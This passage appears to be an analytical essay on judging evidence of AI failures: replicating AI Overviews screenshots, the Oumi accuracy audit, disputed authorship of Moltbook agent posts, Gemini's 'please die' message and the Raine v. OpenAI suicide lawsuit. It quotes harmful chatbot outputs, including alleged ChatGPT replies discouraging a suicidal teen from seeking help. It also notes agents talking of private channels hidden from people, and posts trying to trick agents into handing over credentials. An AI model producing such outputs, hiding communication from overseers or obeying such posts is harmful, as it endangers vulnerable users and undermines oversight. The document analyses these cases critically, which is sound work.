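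Suppose the reader first considers three possibilities equally likely: a fake, a genuine 1-in-1,000 failure, and a genuine failure that occurs half the time. After 20 clean searches, the chance of a fake rises from 33% to 50.5%, and that of the rare failure to 49.5%. There is almost no chance left that the failure is a common one, but the screenshot is about as likely to be genuine as fake. By the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 clean searches to make a 1-in-1,000 failure implausible.

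A failed replication therefore counts against the claim that a system often gives some answer. It is very weak evidence that somebody faked the screenshot, unless there is already reason to expect a genuine failure to be common. There was for the rock answer, because the satirical page would have turned up in most searches. Other wrong answers may appear only rarely, but enough people use Google for somebody to see them.

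### Answers that disappear

The table also depends on the system staying the same, but in May 2024 the system was changing daily. According to The Verge (2024), Google was racing to disable AI Overviews by hand for specific searches as memes appeared, so many of the answers disappeared soon after people posted them. beSpacific, a blog that excerpted The Verge's reporting, quotes Google spokesperson Meghann Farnsworth saying that the company "couldn't reproduce" some examples and confirming that it was "taking swift action" to remove overviews on certain queries. In the quoted remarks, Farnsworth does not say which examples Google failed to reproduce, how many times it tried, or whether it tried before removing the overviews.

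If Google has removed an answer, every later search will be free of it, however common it was. Even a modest chance of removal therefore weakens the evidence from repeated searches enormously. Take the failure that occurs half the time, and suppose there is a 20% chance that Google removed it before the reader began. The probability of 20 clean searches is then

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times (0.5)^{20} \approx 20\%$$

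instead of one in a million. The clean searches still favor a fake over this kind of failure, but by 5 to 1, not by a million to 1. Running another thousand searches would not help, since none of them can show what Google displayed the day before.

Google had good reasons to remove bad answers quickly, some of them related to screenshots. Willison (2024), in *Some goofy results from ‘AI Overviews’ in Google Search*, mentions having heard that AI companies talk internally about "screenshot attacks", bugs whose main risk is that someone will post an embarrassing picture. Removing dangerous advice is clearly better for users than leaving it up. But it also removes the easiest way to check a screenshot, and the answers shown in the screenshots that attract the most attention are removed fastest.

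Several reporters had trouble reproducing the outputs. By the time Platformer published its account, Google had stopped recommending rocks. The newsletter Indicator ran a set of searches on May 23, 2024, about "mewing", a tongue posture that supposedly improves the jawline, and days later could not reproduce all of the results. Overviews seemed to appear less often, although a few new ones turned up. Roytburg (2024) reports in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back, with the help of Google’s AI overviews* that in June The Verge could still get the glue recommendation, while Fortune reporters who searched for pizza, cheese and glue got no overview.

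A search that returns no overview should not count as an error-free repeat. It shows that Google chose not to answer that time, but not what an overview would have contained. A tester who runs 20 searches and sees four overviews has four results.

Press coverage of a wrong answer can also lead to a later correction or another failure. The glue recommendation that The Verge got in June cited a Business Insider article about the glue fiasco. Upworthy's *A factual Google search about Maria Von Trapp shows why its ‘AI overview’ can’t be trusted* describes an overview that wrongly indicated that Maria von Trapp, whose life inspired *The Sound of Music*, remarried after her husband's death. When the writer repeated the search, the overview gave the right answer and cited the writer's own article. A fake could even become real this way, if an overview drew on articles that took it to be genuine.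 Reproducing a screenshot is most convincing soon after the original appears, before much has been written about it.

In 2026, a Munich court ruled on a complaint by two publishing companies that AI Overviews falsely linked them to subscription scams. According to the timeline in PPC Land (2026), searches on January 20 and January 26 returned similar accusations, and a search on February 10, after the publishers' lawyers had written to Google, still returned a text "similar in key respects". Google argued that it had since removed the texts and that there was no longer a risk of repetition. The court disagreed, because it could not reliably rule out a recurrence with the algorithms in use and Google had not given a binding promise backed by a penalty. The injunction is interim, as Vetrugno (2026) notes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, and Google is set to appeal, according to So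 (2026) in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*.

The publishers needed to show only that Google had displayed the answer and might do so again, not that the answer was common. Searches on three dates were much better evidence of this than a single screenshot of unknown origin would have been. The failure rate is still unknown, because nobody reported how many searches did not produce the answer.

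### Incomplete screenshots

A genuine screenshot can still mislead by leaving something out. One 2024 overview told people in bold type to clean a washing machine with "chlorine bleach and white vinegar", a mixture that can produce chlorine gas. In smaller type, it told them to use one and then the other. A screenshot of only the bold line would make the advice look worse than it was. The full overview was still badly designed, because a hurried reader might stop at the bold line.

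The Guardian collected AI Overviews on medical questions and showed them to charities and other experts, several of whom found them misleading or wrong. Google's main defense, in January 2026, was that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", according to Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice*. Google added that, as far as it could assess, the overviews linked to reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice.

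Whether missing text matters depends on the complaint. One overview advised pancreatic cancer patients to avoid high-fat foods, which a specialist at Pancreatic Cancer UK called "completely incorrect". Google responded that the overview went on to distinguish between types of fatty food, according to Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'*. The full text could weaken the complaint if it told these patients that they may need fat. Another overview listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer, when it screens for cervical cancer. Additional text would not make that correct unless it withdrew the statement.

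Repeating the searches could not resolve the dispute. When the Tom's Guide reporter tried one of the disputed queries, about the normal range for liver blood tests, no overview appeared. The overview on vaginal cancer now made the distinction about pap tests. Storyboard18 reported that Google had removed overviews for some of the liver queries after the investigation. The Guardian had also found that the same search could return different summaries at different times. If the Guardian had published a complete capture of each overview, with the cited links and the date, Google's objection about context would have been much easier to assess.

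### One violation in 7 million

Google wrote in its May 2024 blog post that fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that showed an AI Overview had produced a violation of its content policies. That allows up to about 143 violations per billion such queries.

The figure counts violations, which Google defined as information that is "potentially harmful, obscene, or otherwise violative", so it is not an error rate. The claim that Andrew Jackson graduated in 2005 is false but would hardly qualify. Even the glue recommendation may not have counted, since Google's post calls it "less-than-helpful advice". Google wrote only that the accuracy of AI Overviews was on a par with that of featured snippets, an older feature that displays extracts from web pages. It gave no percentage for either.

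The figure also counts unique queries, so a query typed by a million people presumably counts once, as does a query typed by one person. If a common query produced a harmful overview, many more people could see it than the figure suggests, but the figure would exaggerate the share of searches affected if the violations were all on queries that only one person ever typed. Multiplying the rate by the billions of searches Google handles each day would not give the number of harmful overviews, because many searches are repeats and many show no overview.

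Google also did not explain how it looked for violations. An automated filter would miss any violation it had not learned to recognize. Because a query can produce different overviews, it matters whether Google checked every overview it displayed for a query or only one. If it checked only one, it would have a 99% chance of missing a harmful answer that appears in 1% of searches for that query.

If accurate, the number supports Google's claim that harmful overviews were rare. It is weak evidence that a particular screenshot is fake, since 143 cases per billion queries would still give reporters plenty of genuine examples.

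### "Is it 2025?"

In May 2025, a simpler failure provided a better test of checking a screenshot by running the search again. A Reddit user posted a screenshot in which Google's AI Overview answered "Is it 2025?" by stating that the year was 2024. Futurism's *What Year Is It?* (2025) notes that WIRED reported the same error. Android Authority also got the wrong year when it tried the query, as it described in *Don't Google "Is it 2025?" unless you want to laugh at the state of AI* (2025), so readers had no need to wonder whether the Reddit user had edited the page.

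Very few repeats are enough to establish a failure this common. If someone runs the query three times and gets the wrong year every time, they can be 95% confident that it fails more than 37% of the time, as long as they planned on three searches and counted them all.

Three searches are much less useful for showing that a failure has gone. On May 30, two days after its original article, Android Authority announced that Google had fixed the answer, and TechCrunch had also found it corrected. But Schwartz (2025), in *Google AI Overview thinks it's still 2024, sometimes*, kept trying and found that the overview still gave 2024 about a tenth of the time. It once answered, "No, it is not 2025. The current year is 2025." If the overview fails 1 time in 10, a single search gives the right answer 90% of the time and three in a row are all right 73% of the time, so a reporter could easily have checked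 the fix and told readers that the problem was over.

Schwartz did not report the number of searches, so "about a tenth" is hard to interpret. Two failures in 20 searches, for example, would give a 95% interval from about 1% to 32%. Still, one wrong answer after the announcement is enough to refute the claim that the answer was fixed for everyone. A failure rate of about one in ten is also a real improvement, because several outlets had found the failure easily before.

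Schwartz suspected a manual fix because the correct overviews began "Yes, according to the provided information", although the user had provided none. Google may instead have started placing the date in the model's hidden context, and the wording alone can't show which explanation is right.

### The Oumi audit

Measuring how often AI Overviews are wrong in general requires choosing the questions before seeing the answers. The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI startup, to do this, and the resulting article also ran in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* Oumi searched Google for 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers that OpenAI built to test language models. In October 2025, when a Gemini 2 model wrote the answers to the most complex questions, 85% of the overviews were correct. In February 2026, after Google had moved to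 Gemini 3, 91% were correct.

According to *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), a program opened a browser, ran each search and took a screenshot of the overview. Other software converted the picture to text and collected the passages that the overview cited. GPT-5 then compared each answer with the known one, and Oumi's own model checked whether the cited passages supported every claim. The program repeated a search only when no overview appeared or when it could not open a cited page, never because of the answer's content. The main difference from a viral post, which also relies on screenshots, is that Oumi took them whether the answers were good or bad.

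Webb's breakdown for Gemini 3 covers only 1,609 overviews, or 37% of the questions. Oumi left out overviews if it could not match all their citations to specific passages, and those it excluded may have been more or less accurate than the rest. Of the 1,609 overviews, 630 (39%) were both correct and fully supported by their sources, and another 842 were correct but contained at least one unsupported claim.

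Webb also compares the two Gemini versions on 158 questions for which Oumi had usable results from both rounds. Accuracy rose from 89% to 94%. Using the same questions makes the comparison fairer, but there are so few that the 5-point gain is only about one and a half standard errors if the two rounds are treated as independent samples. The gain is in the same direction as the headline figures but isn't strong evidence by itself.

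Google responded that the study had "serious holes". Its spokesperson, Ned Adriance, objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for. Errors in the answer key matter when the measured failure rate is only 9%. If 2 in 100 overviews were marked wrong because of a mistake by OpenAI or GPT-5, those would be more than a fifth of the failures. Webb replies that Google has a corrected version of the test, with about a quarter of the questions, and that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about 3 points. That suggests the answer key is not responsible for most of the failures, though these scores are for the models, not AI Overviews.

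The objection about realistic searches is stronger. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, OpenAI kept questions for SimpleQA that at least one AI model had got wrong, so they are deliberately harder than average. But OpenAI intended them for models without internet access, and a search engine can look up the answers. Nobody outside Google can easily tell which effect is larger. Google could measure accuracy on a random sample of real searches and publish the result.

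The Times article also reports Oumi's estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. This is too high even if the 9% error rate is right, because not every search shows an overview. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, so a 9% error rate would mean about 51 million wrong answers an hour if every search showed one. Search Engine Journal cites data from the marketing company Ahrefs in which 44.1% of certain medical queries triggered an overview, more than double the overall rate. That puts the overall rate below about 22% and reduces the estimate to roughly 11 million an hour or less. This correction is rough because Ahrefs counted results pages, not actual searches, but people could still take a great many screenshots if there were millions of errors an hour.

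None of these percentages measures how often the query behind a viral answer fails. An average error rate of 9% could mean that Google always fails on 9% of the questions, or that it fails on every question 9% of the time. Someone who repeats a failed query 20 times would get 20 wrong answers in the first case, but would have a 15% chance of getting 20 right ones in the second. Both probably happen, since the same query can get a right answer and a wrong one seconds apart, according to the Times article. Oumi recorded only one overview per question in each round, so its totals can't distinguish the two.

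The audit also covered only short questions with a single correct answer, such as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum (1986, though the overview gave 1987). People who ask how to keep cheese on a pizza or cope with depression want advice, and an error rate for dates and names is a poor guide to how often that advice is dangerous.

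## Moltbook and posts attributed to AI agents, 2026

A genuine post on Moltbook was not necessarily written by an AI, whereas a genuine screenshot of an AI Overview shows an answer that Google's system wrote. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook in late January 2026 as a Reddit-like forum where only AI agents were meant to post and people could only watch. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for its owner, such as sorting email. Many of the agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that people install on their own computers.

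Screenshots of the strangest posts spread within days. Some agents seemed to want encrypted channels where people could not read their messages, and according to one headline, the site was threatening a "total purge" of humanity. According to Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?* (2026), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called Moltbook "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. He later conceded that many of the posts were fake or explicitly prompted.

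### Three screenshots about private channels

*In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) describes an investigation of the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, traced two of them to the accounts of people marketing AI messaging apps and found that the third showed a post that did not exist.

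The third screenshot was probably a fake, like the Golden Gate Bridge answer. Some doubt remains because Moltbook did delete posts, and a later search would find neither a deleted post nor an invented one. A copy of the site from the day of the screenshot would show whether the post existed.

The other two posts were real. Stewart showed that the agents' owners had a commercial reason to want them, which makes human involvement likely, but he did not show that the owners typed them. An agent that helps someone sell a messaging app may have notes about the app in its hidden context and bring up private messaging without being told to. Stewart left this open when he told Field (2026), in *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*, that people seemed to have written or at least directed some of the viral posts. He also chose the screenshots because they were viral, so they can't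 be used to estimate what share of all posts had human authors.

### How people could write or steer posts

The simplest way for a person to post as an agent was to send the text directly. Agents posted through Moltbook's programming interface, which accepted text from any program that supplied an agent's secret key, so an owner could use the key to post their own words. According to *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz, the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. A Wired reporter found it easy to pose as a bot. The hacker Jamieson O'Reilly told Field that human authorship was "close to impossible to measure", since the interface receives only the finished text. O'Reilly also tricked Grok, xAI's chatbot, into posting a verification code on X, which gave him a verified Moltbook account in Grok's name.

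For a time, strangers could also post as other people's agents. O'Reilly and Wiz separately discovered that Moltbook's database, including the secret keys of every registered agent, was open to the public. 404 Media reported the problem and, according to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents*, confirmed it independently. Wiz could also change existing posts, and rewrote one as a test. Moltbook blocked such changes at 00:44 UTC on February 1. For any post made before then, the account name does not establish whose agent posted it, and the text may not be the original. Nobody has established how many strangers tampered with posts.

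Owners could also tell an agent what to write. The Daily Dot describes a user who published screenshots of themselves telling a bot to post its plan to "overthrow humanity". Each OpenClaw agent reads a file that describes its personality, so instructions in that file apply to everything it posts. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian laboratory, identified agents called "AdolfHitler" and "TheHackerMan" as the most prolific manipulators on the site. One of the researchers says in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* that the agents "were instructed to have this behaviour". Moltbook supplied its own file, which suggested topics such as life as an agent.

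A post's value as evidence about a model depends on how the post was produced, which a screenshot would not reveal. If the owner typed the words, the post is not evidence about the model. If the owner asked for a plan to overthrow humanity and the model wrote one, the post refutes the claim that the model never writes such plans, but it does not show that the model would write one unasked. If the agent had only a general instruction to take part in the forum, the post shows that the model can raise the subject without a specific request.

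### Li's timing method

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tried to separate these cases by looking at when accounts posted. OpenClaw wakes each agent on a regular cycle called the heartbeat, which, according to Li, Moltbook's instructions set to at least four hours. On waking, the agent reads the forum and decides whether to post. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly regular intervals, while an owner who prompted it at will would make the intervals irregular.

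Li measured irregularity by the coefficient of variation (CoV), which is the standard deviation of the times between an account's posts divided by their mean:

$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

An account that posts exactly every four hours has a CoV of 0. One with intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours also posts every four hours on average, but its CoV is 1.3. Li classed accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and those in between as mixed.

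The first version of the study, dated February 7, covered 91,792 posts. Of the 7,807 accounts with at least three posts, the method classified 26.5% as autonomous and 36.8% as human-influenced. Five days later, Li released a revision that covered 226,938 posts and required at least five posts per account. The autonomous share fell to 15.3% and the human-influenced share rose to 54.8%. The method could not classify 82% of accounts because they had too few posts.

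Li then searched for the earliest post on each of six viral themes and checked the timing of the account that posted it. The table also shows how each theme's share of posts changed after a shutdown in early February, when Moltbook reset all keys and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. The last two columns come from the revised version.

| Theme | Timing of the first account | Fall in share after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
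|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed (CoV 0.88) | 7.2-fold | Human |
| Talk of "my human" | Too few posts | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
| Secret languages | Too few posts | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

In the first version, three themes began with signs of human intervention, one was mixed, two were unclassifiable, and none began with a clearly autonomous account. Li concluded that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven".

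The revision moved hostility to humans into the human category by adding a rule that a theme also counts as human if its share falls by more than half after the shutdown. But talk of "my human" fell almost fourfold, and Li attributed that to a disruption of the site's topic suggestions. A theme's share can therefore fall for reasons other than the absence of people. Novelty could have worn off, or the tens of thousands of accounts that joined later could have posted about other topics.

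Secret languages, the theme closest to Stewart's screenshots, is one of the two themes that the study could not classify by timing, and its share fell the least. The study therefore adds almost nothing to what Stewart found about those posts.

### Testing the method

Suppose that Li's classification of accounts is perfect. Only four of the six first accounts could be classified, and most accounts on the site were not autonomous anyway. If the four were a random draw from the accounts in the first version, the chance that none would be autonomous is

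$$(1-0.265)^4 \approx 29\%$$

With the revised share of 15.3%, the chance is 51%. So even if the viral themes were no more human-driven than the rest of the site, it would be unsurprising that none of them began with a clearly autonomous account.

The classification is also doubtful because an agent can wake without posting. If it posts on a random fraction $q$ of its wake-ups, the CoV of its intervals is $\sqrt{1-q}$ in the long run. An agent that posts on half of its wake-ups has a CoV of 0.71 and counts as mixed, even though no human has intervened. To count as autonomous, it must post on more than three quarters of them.

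A shorter heartbeat makes this worse. The Decoder's *Moltbook, the 'thriving' social network for AI agents* reports that the security company Zenity Labs found a 30-minute cycle, or 48 wake-ups a day. An agent that posted at five of those wake-ups, chosen at random, would have a CoV of about 0.95, and with so few posts, chance could easily push it over 1.0. Li's data also fit a four-hour cycle badly, because the accounts classed as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day and a four-hour cycle allows only six wake-ups.

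The shutdown could also make a regularly posting agent look human-influenced. Li describes discarding intervals shorter than one second but does not mention discarding the shutdown, which left a long gap in the record of every account that was active before and after it. If the shutdown lasted 44 hours, as Li says, an agent that otherwise posted every four hours for the full fourteen days of the study would have a CoV of 1.02 and be classified as "human-influenced". But the start and end times in the paper are 68 hours apart, which would raise the CoV to 1.56. Those times are also uncertain, because Wiz was editing a post on the site about seven hours after Li says it went offline.

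The same gap weakens Li's main check on the method. Irregular timing appeared in 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, compared with 36.9% overall, and Li took this as confirmation that people had brought their agents back first. But an account that posted both before the shutdown and soon after it would tend to look irregular no matter who ran it. Li also contradicts this conclusion elsewhere in the revised paper, writing that the heartbeat-driven agents returned before the human operators.

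In the first version, timing agreed weakly with other signs of human involvement. For example, 28.5% of the most irregular accounts had owners with no followers on X, compared with 18.3% of the most regular ones. Li argued that random variation would not produce such a pattern. The agreement disappeared in the larger dataset, and Li now describes timing, content and ownership as separate dimensions of human influence. That may be true, but by Li's original argument, the loss of agreement should lower confidence in the method.

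Regular timing also does not show that an agent acted on its own. A script can post a person's words every four hours, and an agent whose owner has told it to be hateful will post hateful content at regular intervals. Li acknowledges that operators could imitate the heartbeat and that the study had no posts of known authorship to test the method against.

Timing is better evidence that accounts were working together. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in the first dataset, and when they commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. A shared script is the obvious explanation, although a language model may still have written them.

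The Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies how material spreads online, examined about 47,000 posts from Moltbook's first three days. According to Li, it concluded that whether people or AI wrote the posts was "fundamentally ambiguous". Li objects that the institute treated a difficulty as a conclusion, but the conclusion still seems right for individual posts. The timing data do not resolve the ambiguity, and Tran's *Lessons from Moltbook* also describes few reliable cues to whether an account was an agent, a human or an impersonator.

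### The case for taking the agents seriously

Wiz's test post showed that people could post on Moltbook, so *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) is wrong to assume that there were no human users in the interaction loop. An owner could also set up an agent and leave it running without directing each of its posts. Cobus Greyling of the software company Kore.ai, quoted in Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026), therefore overstates human control when he says that "nothing happens without explicit human direction".

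The best evidence that agents could produce this material themselves comes from a small experiment by Scott Alexander. He connected his own agent to Moltbook, and it wrote posts much like the others, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*. Unlike readers of a screenshot, Alexander could know what the agent had been told. He also noted that Claude, the model behind many of the agents, tends to drift into talk of consciousness when talking with another copy of itself. Language models easily write text like the first consciousness post, which discussed error correction in quantum computing and neuroscience, although Li had treated its sophistication as a sign of human composition. One agent's posts are not enough to estimate what share of the viral posts arose this way, but they do refute the idea that all of them needed a human author.

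A model can also write about secret channels without planning to set one up. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, argues in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) that models have learned from both Reddit and science fiction, so an agent told to post on Moltbook will produce something like a Reddit comment with AI tropes. Evidence of a plan would have to come from what agents did. Wiz found 4,060 private conversations between agents in the open database. Some contained credentials for other services, including OpenAI keys, which were exposed whether or not a person had prompted the conversations.

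Rates are harder to establish. Li found keywords for hostility to humans in 0.43% of posts before the shutdown. At the peak of nearly 43,000 posts a day, that would be about 185 posts daily, enough to supply many alarming screenshots. But the keywords included "humans are", which also appears in friendly posts. The accounts also weren't independent, since Wiz counted about 17,000 owners behind 1.5 million agents. Wiz researcher Gal Nagli told Huamani that he had directed his own agent to register a million users.

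*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analyzed over 4 million posts and found that activity and popularity followed many of the same statistical patterns as on human forums. The resemblance could be a real property of agents in groups, but it is hard to interpret because people wrote or scripted an unknown share of the posts.

Whether a person or an agent wrote a post matters less for security. *When Agents Talk* (2026) classified 18.28% of the posts it studied as toxic, manipulative or malicious, including attempts to get agents to hand over credentials. Such a post is dangerous to an agent that reads it even if a person wrote it. George Chalhoub, a professor at University College London, told Fortune (2026) that the spectacle was mostly performative and partly faked but worth attention "as a warning, not a celebration". Stewart also thinks that scheming by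 AI systems is a real concern, but he objected that Moltbook was "not a very clean experiment" for observing it.

### Records that would have settled authorship

Moltbook's server logs could show which key sent a post, when, from which network address, and whether anyone edited it later. This would help expose posts made with stolen keys. According to lambpetros in *The Moltbook Phenomenon*, Meta bought the site in March 2026, so it presumably has any logs that survive. But even complete logs would not show whether a person or a model wrote the text before it reached the site.

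To find out where a post's words came from, an investigator would need the agent's session log, a timestamped record of all the model's inputs and outputs that also gives the model version. If the post matches an output in the log, the model generated the words. The input just before that output would show whether the owner had dictated them, suggested the topic, or played no part because a heartbeat woke the agent. Owners could alter a log on their own computers, so a matching copy from the company that ran the model would be much stronger evidence. No such copy would exist if the owner ran the model at home.

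Other people could also use the log, the personality file and the posts the agent had read to rerun it many times without prompting from its owner. If the agent asked for a private channel in 30 of 100 runs, the marketer's involvement would matter much less. If it never asked in 100 runs, the rule of three would put its probability of asking below about 3%, and the owner's instructions would be the more likely source of the post.

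## Shared and excerpted chat logs: a Gemini message and the Raine lawsuit

Google and OpenAI let users publish a stored conversation through a link to the company's website. Readers can see part of the developer's session log there, so they do not have to trust a screenshot. In November 2024, a family used such a link to publish a conversation in which Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die.

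The student, Vidhay Reddy, was a 29-year-old in Michigan. According to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, he was getting homework help on the challenges facing aging adults, with his sister Sumedha next to him. About 20 prompts in, by the count in Tom's Hardware's *Gemini AI tells the user to die*, Gemini answered a true-or-false question with a message that began "This is for you, human" and ended "Please die. Please." *Google Gemini sends threatening message to student* dates the exchange to November 13. Information Age reported that Sumedha Reddy posted screenshots and the link on Reddit.

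### What the link settled

Anyone who opened the link loaded the page from Google's servers. The trick behind the fake Golden Gate Bridge answer changes a page only in one person's browser, so it could not have changed what others saw here. According to Google's help page on sharing, a shared page also stays as it was when the user created the link, even if the user later edits or continues the chat.

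Google did not dispute the message. It told CBS News that "Large language models can sometimes respond with non-sensical responses" and that it was taking action to prevent similar ones. "Non-sensical" is an odd word for a message whose meaning was clear, but Google's admission and the link together leave very little doubt that Gemini generated it.

Some readers still suspected a trick, because nothing in the visible conversation seemed to explain the message. MSPoweruser's *Shocking Google Gemini response tells user to die* mentions speculation that a malicious prompt had entered through a Google Docs file or a Gem, a version of Gemini that follows a user's saved instructions. Others noticed the stray word "Listen" in the last prompt and wondered whether Reddy had spoken instructions that didn't appear in the transcript.

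The theory that Reddy used a Gem is the easiest to check. Google's help page says that a shared chat made with a Gem shows the Gem's name and that other people cannot continue the chat. Strangers continued Reddy's chat, so if the same rules applied in November 2024, Reddy was not using a Gem.

The word "Listen" also has an ordinary explanation. A poster in *Regarding viral post where gemini tells user to "please die"*, a thread on Google's developer forum, pointed out that the last prompt included extra text pasted from an online test. Test pages often have a button that reads a question aloud, and copying the page would copy the button's label. The poster also argued that Gemini had recognized the cheating and responded appropriately. The transcript can't establish that. Rerunning the conversation with and without the pasted text would show whether the text made a difference, but not why.

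Only Google, which had the full record, could rule out every form of missing input. It would have had a good reason to mention hidden instructions if it had found any, so its silence is some evidence that there were none. That evidence is limited because Google also told Information Age that it was still investigating.

### What a link can leave out

A hosted link proves that certain words are in the developer's record, but it may not show everything that produced them. The table compares Google's help page with OpenAI's descriptions of ChatGPT links in *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* and *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ (Enterprise Version)*, the last of which covers business accounts.

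| | Gemini link | ChatGPT link |
|---|---|---|
| Length | One prompt and response, or the whole chat | One response, or the conversation |
| Messages after the link's creation | Absent | Absent unless the user updates the link (business accounts) |
| User's saved instructions | Optional for a Gem | Hidden |
| Uploaded material | Images visible | Images and files in some cases |
| Name of the person sharing | Absent | Absent by default |

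The hidden instructions matter most, because ChatGPT applies a user's custom instructions to every chat but does not show them to people who open a shared link. Suppose someone saves the instruction "If I ask about the weather, insult me", asks about the weather and shares the chat. The link will show a harmless question and an abusive answer on OpenAI's own website. The text will be authentic, but a reader could wrongly conclude that ChatGPT insults people just for asking about the weather.

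A link to a single response allows the same deception without saved instructions, because the user can ask for the insult in an earlier message and not share that message. Reddy's link was much better evidence because it covered the whole chat.

Readers also need to know about discarded attempts. Gemini at the time generated several drafts of a response, and a user who dislikes one answer can usually ask for another. The shared page includes only the path the user kept, so, like a screenshot, it doesn't show how many tries there were. Rerunning a conversation also requires the model version, the settings and any saved memory, and Google doesn't promise any of these in its description of the shared page.

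### Whether the message could recur

Google called the message "an isolated incident, specific to this conversation". That could mean that this conversation would often produce a hostile reply if rerun, or that every conversation carries the same tiny risk of one. The Oumi audit did not settle the same question about Google's wrong answers, and only rerunning Reddy's conversation could settle it here.

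Some users tried something close to this by continuing the chat from the shared link. According to PPC Land, they got further messages encouraging self-harm. One user found that these appeared "pretty often if you have 1 trailing space". An invisible space had also spoiled GPT-3's subtraction. Another user, Kol Tregaskes, documented three harmful drafts in a row before Gemini produced a message about crisis resources.

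These results are some evidence that the first message was not a one-in-a-million output, but weaker evidence than they seem. Anyone who continued the chat was sending Gemini a conversation that already contained "Please die", and a language model may well continue in the same tone. A proper replication would remove the hostile message, send the last prompt again and count the outcomes. The users who continued the chat also did not report how many attempts they made.

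Google then began disabling further sharing and continuation of the conversation. This protected users but also removed the best way to check the conversation independently. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 845* records the link's address, which does not preserve the page's contents. According to Google's help page, public links expire after six months by default.

An authentic failure may therefore never come back. The developer may have changed the model, the hidden context may be gone, or the failure may be so rare that nobody sees it twice. The exact wording is even less likely to return. Gemini's message ran to 60 words, or roughly 75 tokens with punctuation. If each token had a 90% chance of being the same on a second run, the whole message would come out the same with probability

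$$0.9^{75} \approx 0.04\%$$

or about once in 2,700 runs. A replication should look for any message telling the user to die, and as with the disputed AI Overviews, failing to get one says little about whether the original was real.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

The Gemini dispute was about one message in a short chat that anyone could read. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parties disagree about months of conversation, most of which the public has not seen.

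Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on August 26, 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, at 16. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous September. The parents allege in the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) that the chatbot became his closest confidant, drew him away from his family and gave him information about methods of suicide. They found the conversations when they searched his devices after his death.

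Much of the complaint's force comes from quotations. In one exchange, Adam allegedly wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan where someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to leave it, adding, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." In another, he allegedly wrote that he did not want his parents to think they had done something wrong, and ChatGPT replied, "That doesn't mean you owe them survival."

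The lawyers shortened many of these quotations, but the complaint gives the second exchange at two lengths, which shows what the shorter one omits. In the shorter version, the lawyers say that ChatGPT offered to write the first draft of a suicide note. "First draft" is their wording. In the longer version, ChatGPT tells Adam that his parents will carry the weight for the rest of their lives. It then suggests a letter to them and offers to help with "Every word", or just to sit with him while he writes. The longer version sounds less cold, but ChatGPT still offers to help a suicidal 16-year-old write a farewell letter.

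The two versions also give different dates for the exchange. The short one puts it five days before Adam's death, and the long one puts it in the early hours of April 10, the day before he died. This may be a drafting error, and the timestamps in a session log would show the correct date.

OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published the same day, OpenAI objected that the complaint contained "selective portions of his chats that require more context". It did not call the quotations fake. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI argued that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause the death. It said that Adam had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used the chatbot. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot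 safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that, according to OpenAI, he also told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI accused him of breaking its rules, including one against bypassing safety measures.

### Two sets of counts

Both sides also counted things in the chat history. All of these figures are allegations.

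| Side | What it counted | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Adam's mentions of suicide | 213 |
| Family | ChatGPT's mentions of suicide | 1,275 |
| Family | Messages that OpenAI's filter flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| Family | Flagged messages that scored over 50% confidence | 181 |
| Family | Flagged messages that scored over 90% confidence | 23 |
| OpenAI | Times ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources or trusted people | More than 100 |

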